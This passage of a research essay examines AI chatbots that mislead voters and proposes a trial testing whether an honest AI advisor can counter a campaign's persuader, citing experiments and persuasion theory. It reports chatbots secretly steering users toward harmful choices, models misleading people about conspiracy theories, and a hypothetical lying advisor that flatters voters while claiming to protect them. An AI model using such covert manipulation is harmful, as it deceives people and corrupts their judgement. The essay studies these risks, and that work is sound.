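In the British experiment with policy chatbots, showing people the chatbot's secret instructions halved its effect, but labeling the content as AI-generated made no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label told people something they already knew. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The label follows the approach of European Union rules that took effect on 2 August 2026, which require developers to tell people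 when they are talking to an AI. Separate EU rules on political advertising require a named sponsor but don't cover chatbots.

People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They didn't leave early, and they sent slightly more messages than the group without a notice. The researchers estimated that the disclosure weakened persuasion on all 60 policy issues, and its effect did not clearly depend on whether people already supported the policy.

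The two experiments suggest that a notice works better when it describes what the chatbot is trying to do to the listener than when it marks the content as AI-generated or sponsored, though the settings differ too much to be sure. In both, the warning reached everyone in its group before the conversation began, without anyone having to ask. An advisor that runs in the background and warns users unprompted could do the same, but one that users have to consult in another browser tab could not.

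### How many voters ask

Surveys give very different figures for how many people use chatbots for politics. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from AI chatbots, with young voters and voters of colour the most likely to do so. A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship found that two in five Americans had already used AI tools to look for election information, such as facts about candidates or ballot measures. Because "AI tools" is a broad term, that figure may include people who read an AI summary above their search results, which the May poll treated separately from asking a chatbot. According to the Social Science Research Council, about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (ISD, 2026) puts daily chatbot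 use for any purpose at roughly 25% of American adults.

These figures cover people who look something up. They don't show how many would ask a second AI whether a campaign's claim is true, and that number could be much smaller.

People who consult AI tools may not believe the answers. In the National Conference on Citizenship survey, 40% of respondents trusted AI tools to tell them when, where and how to vote, and 60% had little or no trust in them to be unbiased about candidates. Some of this distrust is healthy, given the errors AI tools make on voting rules. But distrust also limits how much an accurate advisor can help, and the voters who most need a correction may be among those who distrust it.

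Others want a quick answer more than reasons. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five declined at first. When NPR said the voter was in a hurry and wanted a short list that matched her politics, every chatbot except Gemini gave one. Matching candidates to a voter's own priorities is a reasonable service and doesn't require persuading her of anything. But a voter who takes the list to the polling station without seeing the evidence can't tell if the chatbot confused two candidates or took its facts from a site like the Beacon.

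### How far a correction would have to reach

The experiment that misled people about conspiracy theories and then corrected them makes it possible to estimate how many people an advisor would need to reach. Suppose a persuader raises belief in a false claim by $m$ points, and a correction leaves those who receive it $c$ points below where they started. If a share $r$ of the misled people receive the correction, the average change in belief among all of them is

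$$(1-r)\,m-r\,c = m-r\,(m+c).$$

This is zero when

$$r=\frac{m}{m+c}.$$

For the standard GPT-4o, $m$ was 11.9 and $c$ was 3.2, so the correction must reach $11.9/15.1$, or about 79%, of the people the model misled to bring average belief back to its starting level. For the model without safeguards, $m$ was 13.6 and $c$ was 5.8, which gives about 70%. That model misled people more, but the correction also took them further below their starting point.

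The next table applies the formula to some of the shares reported above, as if each were the share of misled people who get a correction.

| Share of misled people who receive the correction | Average change, standard model | Average change, model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | +11.9 | +13.6 |
| 15% (voters who plan to ask chatbots about politics) | +9.6 | +10.7 |
| 22% (readers who noticed the persuasive bookseller) | +8.5 | +9.3 |
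| 40% (people who have used AI for election information) | +5.9 | +5.8 |
| Everyone | −3.2 | −5.8 |

Even the most generous of these shares leaves about half of the misleading effect, or a little less. The estimate is also optimistic because the advisor would lack the researchers' warning and face an opponent that could reply. If its correction has a fraction $s$ of the effect in the experiment, the product $rs$ has to reach 0.79 for the standard model. With 90% of the effect, the advisor would need to reach 88% of misled people. With less than 79%, it couldn't restore the average even if it reached all of them. Errors also raise the share it needs to reach. An advisor that wrongly confirms the false claim 5% of the time, and otherwise works as well as the researchers' correction, would need to reach 83%, assuming that a wrong confirmation leaves belief where the persuader put it.

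The calculation rests on several other assumptions. It assumes that the persuader misled people who consult an advisor as much as everyone else, and that the correction would help them as much, although people who ask for a second opinion may be the ones who were least convinced. It ignores fading, which would shrink the harm over time but might shrink the correction too. Its figures come from conspiracy theories that people half believed, and claims about a county loan could be easier or harder to correct. It also describes only the average effect. When 79% of misled people have received the correction, the other 21% can still vote and still believe the false claim 11.9 points more strongly than they did before the persuader misled them.

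The persuader also has trouble reaching voters. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and they counted both steps when comparing the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaign methods. Most persuasion experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to have the conversation. Participants in the British experiment had to stay for at least two rounds, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot or leave sooner. AISI describes the real-world effects of AI persuasion as uncertain. If only 5% of the county's voters talk to the campaign's chatbot and it raises their belief by 11.9 points, average belief across the electorate rises by about 0.6 points.

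This makes the danger smaller, but the advisor still has to reach 79% of those misled voters. That would be easier if the people who talk to campaign chatbots also consult other chatbots, which seems likely. However, a campaign can reach voters who never talk to its chatbot by putting its claims where general-purpose chatbots will find them. Those voters then hear the claims from the chatbot they trust to check them.

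## Testing an advisor against a persuader

Researchers have corrected people's false beliefs after their conversations with a misleading chatbot ended, but a voter's advisor would have to do this while the campaign's chatbot was still arguing back. Economists have worked out what people can learn from sources with opposing interests, and political scientists have tested how people respond to competing messages.

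### When opponents reveal the truth

A long tradition in political and legal thought holds that competition among persuaders gives people more information. Gentzkow and Kamenica's slides, *Competition in persuasion*, list media-ownership rules, First Amendment law and adversarial courts as examples. The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied when this is true in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. In their theory, interested parties provide verifiable information, so they can hide facts but can't invent them.

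Suppose Measure 12 charges a fee of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000 on each new home, and the voter considers all five equally likely. The campaign against the measure wants her to think the fee is high. It has an official document that states the fee, and it can either show her the document or say nothing.

A careful voter can work out the fee even if the campaign keeps quiet. If the fee were 5,000 dollars, the campaign would show her the document, so its silence means the fee is at most 4,000. Her best guess would then be 2,500, the average of the four remaining amounts. A campaign that knew the fee was 4,000 would rather prove it than leave her guessing 2,500, so silence rules out 4,000 as well. The same reasoning rules out 3,000 and then 2,000, so she learns from one biased source that the fee is 1,000. Milgrom and Roberts likewise found that competition may be unnecessary when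 the person deciding is sophisticated and knows what the interested party wants.

Suppose she draws no conclusion from silence and keeps guessing 3,000 dollars until someone shows her the document. The campaign against the measure will show it if the fee is 4,000 or 5,000 and hide it if the fee is 1,000 or 2,000, so she will overestimate a low fee. A campaign for the measure that has the same document will show it only if the fee is 1,000 or 2,000. If the fee is 3,000, neither side gains by showing it, but her guess is already right. With both campaigns present, she therefore always ends up with the correct figure. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough to lead an unsophisticated listener to the right conclusion, but that it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

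An honest advisor would show her the document whatever the fee was, so she would need only one honest source. But the argument fails without the document. If each side can name any figure, the opponents will always say 5,000 and the supporters 1,000, and she will learn nothing from either. Khan and colleagues' judges avoided this problem because the debaters had verified quotes.

Verifiable facts are not always enough either. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) showed that competition can increase or reduce the information people get, depending on what each side can reveal. Roughly, competing sides are certain to reveal at least as much as colluding ones only if each can add, on its own, whatever the others leave out.

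Suppose the voter wants to know whether the fee will repay the loan. The water department knows what the pipes will cost, and the planning department knows how many homes builders intend to build. Together the two figures would show that the fee is sufficient, but neither is useful alone. Both departments want the measure to pass. A single department with both figures would publish them, but two departments may both keep quiet because neither gains anything by publishing its figure if the other doesn't.

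In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) found that more competition tends to reveal more information when every side can choose from all possible kinds of evidence. An advisor that searches the web has a much narrower choice. It can find the fee clause but not a cost estimate that exists only in the county's files.

Competition can also change what the other sources reveal. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when providing verifiable evidence is costly, an additional source can make each of the others reveal less, and the listener can end up worse off. For example, the campaign for Measure 12 might not pay to explain the fee clearly if it expects advisors to find the clause. When hiding or falsifying information is costly, an additional source can make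 the others reveal more. Advisors could therefore make campaign chatbots more honest if campaigns were penalized for false claims, but they would have less influence on a campaign that can lie without penalty.

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested part of this theory in a laboratory. Two competing senders, disclosing information publicly one after the other, revealed more in total than a single sender did. However, senders in such games choose how informative a signal to provide and can't lie about its result. The finding supports the hope where the text of Measure 12 can settle a claim, but it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot invents a study.

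### The stronger message, the latest or the first

Political scientists have tested competition between ordinary political arguments, which they often call frames. A frame draws attention to one side of an issue. For instance, people oppose an estate tax more when they hear it described as double taxation.

In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported experiments on two issues, a plan to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Adults and students read different combinations of strong and weak arguments, sometimes from one side and sometimes from both. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people read it. Competition between the sides changed the arguments' influence but did not remove it, and it favoured the stronger argument. However, an argument counted as strong if other people had found it persuasive beforehand. The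 arguments appealed to considerations such as open space and economic costs, so neither side was simply telling the truth while the other lied. The experiments therefore could not show whether competition favoured the truer argument.

In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman also varied when people received the competing messages. Messages that arrived together tended to cancel out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who thought carefully about each message as it arrived gave more weight to the first. A campaign that contacts most voters the night before the election therefore has an advantage over an advisor they consulted three weeks earlier.

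In later work on replies to political messages, Chong and Druckman found that replies always worked on people with weak initial opinions, however long the delay, and that repeating the reply could strengthen its effect. The same tactics could be counterproductive with people who held stronger views. An advisor may therefore need to repeat its replies to undecided voters but avoid repeating them to committed ones.

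In most of this research, experimenters choose what people read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) exposed people to messages about health-care policy over time and let some of them choose what to read. Those who chose stuck to the opinion they formed after the first message and rejected later ones. If voters behave the same way with AI, someone who talks to the campaign's chatbot first may not open the advisor, or may use it to look for evidence that supports her new opinion. An experiment that makes everyone read the advisor's reply would miss this problem.

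### Warnings during the conversation

No published experiment seems to have given voters a misleading political chatbot, an honest advisor, both or neither, and then tested their beliefs about true claims as well as false ones. The COVID-19 debates set a lying AI against an honest one, but both were debaters with equal space, and neither worked for the judge. Wachowiak and colleagues came closer to testing an advisor, with a second AI that privately advises a user.

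Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested another kind of protection. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic, such as managing money. The chatbot secretly tried to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden motive behind it. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without the notice, labels or explanations.

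Belief in the statement the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points without the warnings and by 3.3 points with them, even though the chatbot kept trying to persuade people after a warning appeared.

But the warnings depended on information that an advisor would rarely have. The researchers made the chatbot record its tactic and motive before it wrote each reply, and the interface based its warnings on that record. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone, they agreed only moderately with each other. An AI classifier hardly agreed with them, with kappa scores between 0.01 and 0.11 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). An advisor may do better if it checks claims instead of looking for tactics, because it can settle a claim about the fee by reading Measure 12, while people can disagree about whether a sentence is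 manipulative.

People who got the warnings asked for sources or proof in only 21 of their 1,927 messages, and 40.5% of their messages showed no resistance. The warnings protected their beliefs, but their confidence in their final answers still rose by about 11 points, as much as in the group without warnings.

Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings would make people reject good advice too. Distrust may have spread beyond that chatbot. By the end, after the researchers had revealed the deception, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. The belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the warnings. A voter who learns to distrust the campaign's chatbot might therefore distrust her AI advisor as well.

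### A direct trial

Researchers could test the hope by randomly assigning people to five groups.

| Group | What people get | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A chat about an unrelated subject | Shows what people believe without persuasion |
| Persuader alone | The campaign's chatbot | Shows how far it misleads them |
| Advisor alone | The advisor's account of the measure | Shows the advisor's effect with nobody to answer |
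| Both | The chatbot and the advisor, each able to answer the other | Shows whether the advisor protects them |
| Choice | The chatbot, and an advisor they may open | Shows how many people ask, and how much that helps |

The advisor-alone group is easy to leave out, but researchers need it to tell protection from ordinary teaching. Let $N$, $P$, $A$ and $B$ be the average belief in false claims, from 0 to 100, in the groups with neither, the persuader, the advisor and both. The extra effect that the advisor has when there is a persuader to answer is

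$$(B-P)-(A-N).$$

Suppose belief is 40 without the persuader or the advisor, 55 with the persuader alone, 34 with the advisor alone and 43 with both. The advisor lowers belief by 12 points when the persuader is present and by 6 when it isn't, so the extra effect is −6. If the extra effect were zero, the advisor's and persuader's separate effects would just add up, and the advisor would still be useful. If it were positive, the persuader would be weakening the advisor's effect.

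The claims should come from ballot measures that voters in other states decided years ago. Researchers can check these claims against the legal text and official budget reports, and the trial won't mislead people about an election in which they can vote. Each measure could have six claims for each side, three true and three false. The persuader would argue for one side using those claims. Because both sides include false claims, researchers can test whether the advisor corrects both equally well, and whether people accept corrections only when the false claim comes from the side they oppose.

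A pilot would show which false claims people find believable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* first tested its 30 questions on 90 students, and the share who answered correctly ranged from 19% to 88% across questions. A question that nearly everyone can already answer would be a poor test of either AI.

The advisor should see the conversation and be able to search for evidence, but the researchers shouldn't tell it which claims are false or show it the persuader's instructions. They should tell participants only that there are two AI assistants and that either may be wrong, so that the result doesn't depend on trust in the researchers. They should also vary which AI speaks first and which speaks last, to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of its position.

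Some participants should get an advisor that runs on the same model as the persuader, and others should get one that runs on a weaker model, since a campaign may be able to afford a better model than a voter can. Neither AI should have a word limit, and participants should be free to stop reading. Short, equal turns would remove the advantage in volume of text that made AI persuaders hard for human debaters to match.

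A follow-up after a month would show whether the advisor's effect lasts as long as the persuader's. The researchers could not tell participants which claims were false until then, which is another reason to avoid upcoming elections.

In the choice group, the researchers should count everyone they offered the advisor to, including those who never opened it. The people who open it may be those the persuader convinced least, so comparing only them with the persuader-alone group could make the advisor look more effective than it is.

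### Telling protection from doubt

Accuracy on false claims alone is a poor measure, because someone who rejects every claim scores perfectly. Researchers should also record how much people believe the true claims. The two invented advisors below both lower belief in false claims by 20 points, but only the first helps people tell true claims from false ones.

| Invented example | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Gap |
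|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader alone | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| With an advisor that corrects errors | 68 | 40 | 28 |
| With an advisor that spreads doubt | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The main result should be the gap between belief in true and false claims, reported alongside the share of true claims that people reject. Participants would rate all twelve claims, including the six that the persuader didn't use. If belief in those six also falls, the advisor has made people suspicious of the whole subject. Researchers should also record confidence and assess it with the Brier score, since people who are wrong but unsure are probably more likely to check a claim before voting than people who are wrong and certain.

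### How many people it would take

Smith and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the number of participants needed. To compare two groups with a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of $\Delta$ points, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, the number needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+1.28)^2\,(s_1^2+s_2^2)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, which measure how much results vary from person to person. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviations were 25.0 points without warnings and 22.6 with them, and the difference between the groups was 12 points. These figures give 83 people per group.

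That would be too few to test an advisor, which couldn't read the persuader's plans and would probably have a smaller effect. If the advisor's effect were half as large (6 points), each group would need 332 people. Detecting an extra effect of 6 points in the four-group comparison would take about 663 people per group, because the calculation combines the random variation of four averages instead of two.

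The choice group needs far more people. If 40% of its members opened the advisor and their belief fell by 6 points, the group's average would fall by only 2.4 points. Detecting that difference would take about 2,070 people in the choice group and as many in the persuader-alone group. With 663 in each of the other three groups, the trial would need about 6,100 people, or about 8,200 if a quarter of them didn't return after a month. Testing a weaker advisor as well would add several thousand more. A real trial might need fewer people if it asked each person about several false claims, which would reduce random variation. Even 8,200 people is about a tenth of the number that Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their 2025 experiments.

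### Results that would count against the hope

Some disappointing results would point to a problem that developers might fix. If the advisor helped everyone who read it but few people in the choice group opened it, the problem would be how people reach it, and an advisor that appears unprompted might do better. If only the weaker advisor failed, voters would need access to better models. If the benefit disappeared after a month while the false beliefs remained, voters would need to use the advisor again just before the vote.

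An advisor would be a weak defence if people accepted its corrections only of claims that hurt their own side. The average accuracy of voters' beliefs could still improve, because each side would learn about the other's lies, but voters would go on believing the lies they liked. The advisor would also be a weak defence if it helped people tell true claims from false ones only when it had the last word, since the campaign can always send another message.

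If belief in true and false claims fell by the same amount, the advisor would not have protected anyone's judgement. It would hurt accurate campaigns as much as false ones, and a campaign that wanted people to give up on the subject could achieve this by offering them the advisor.

The result most damaging to the case for AI advisors could appear only if the experiment added a group in which the campaign's chatbot is honest and the second AI lies while claiming to protect the voter. People may trust any AI advisor a lot. In the last experiment on wrong assistants, participants relied on AI advisors 83% of the time and on human ones 65% of the time. Across those experiments, flattery was the tactic most associated with success, and a lying advisor can flatter as easily as an honest one. If the lying advisor turned people against true claims as effectively as the honest one turned them against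 false claims, people would be following whichever AI said it was on their side, and a campaign could mislead them by building the advisor instead of the persuader.
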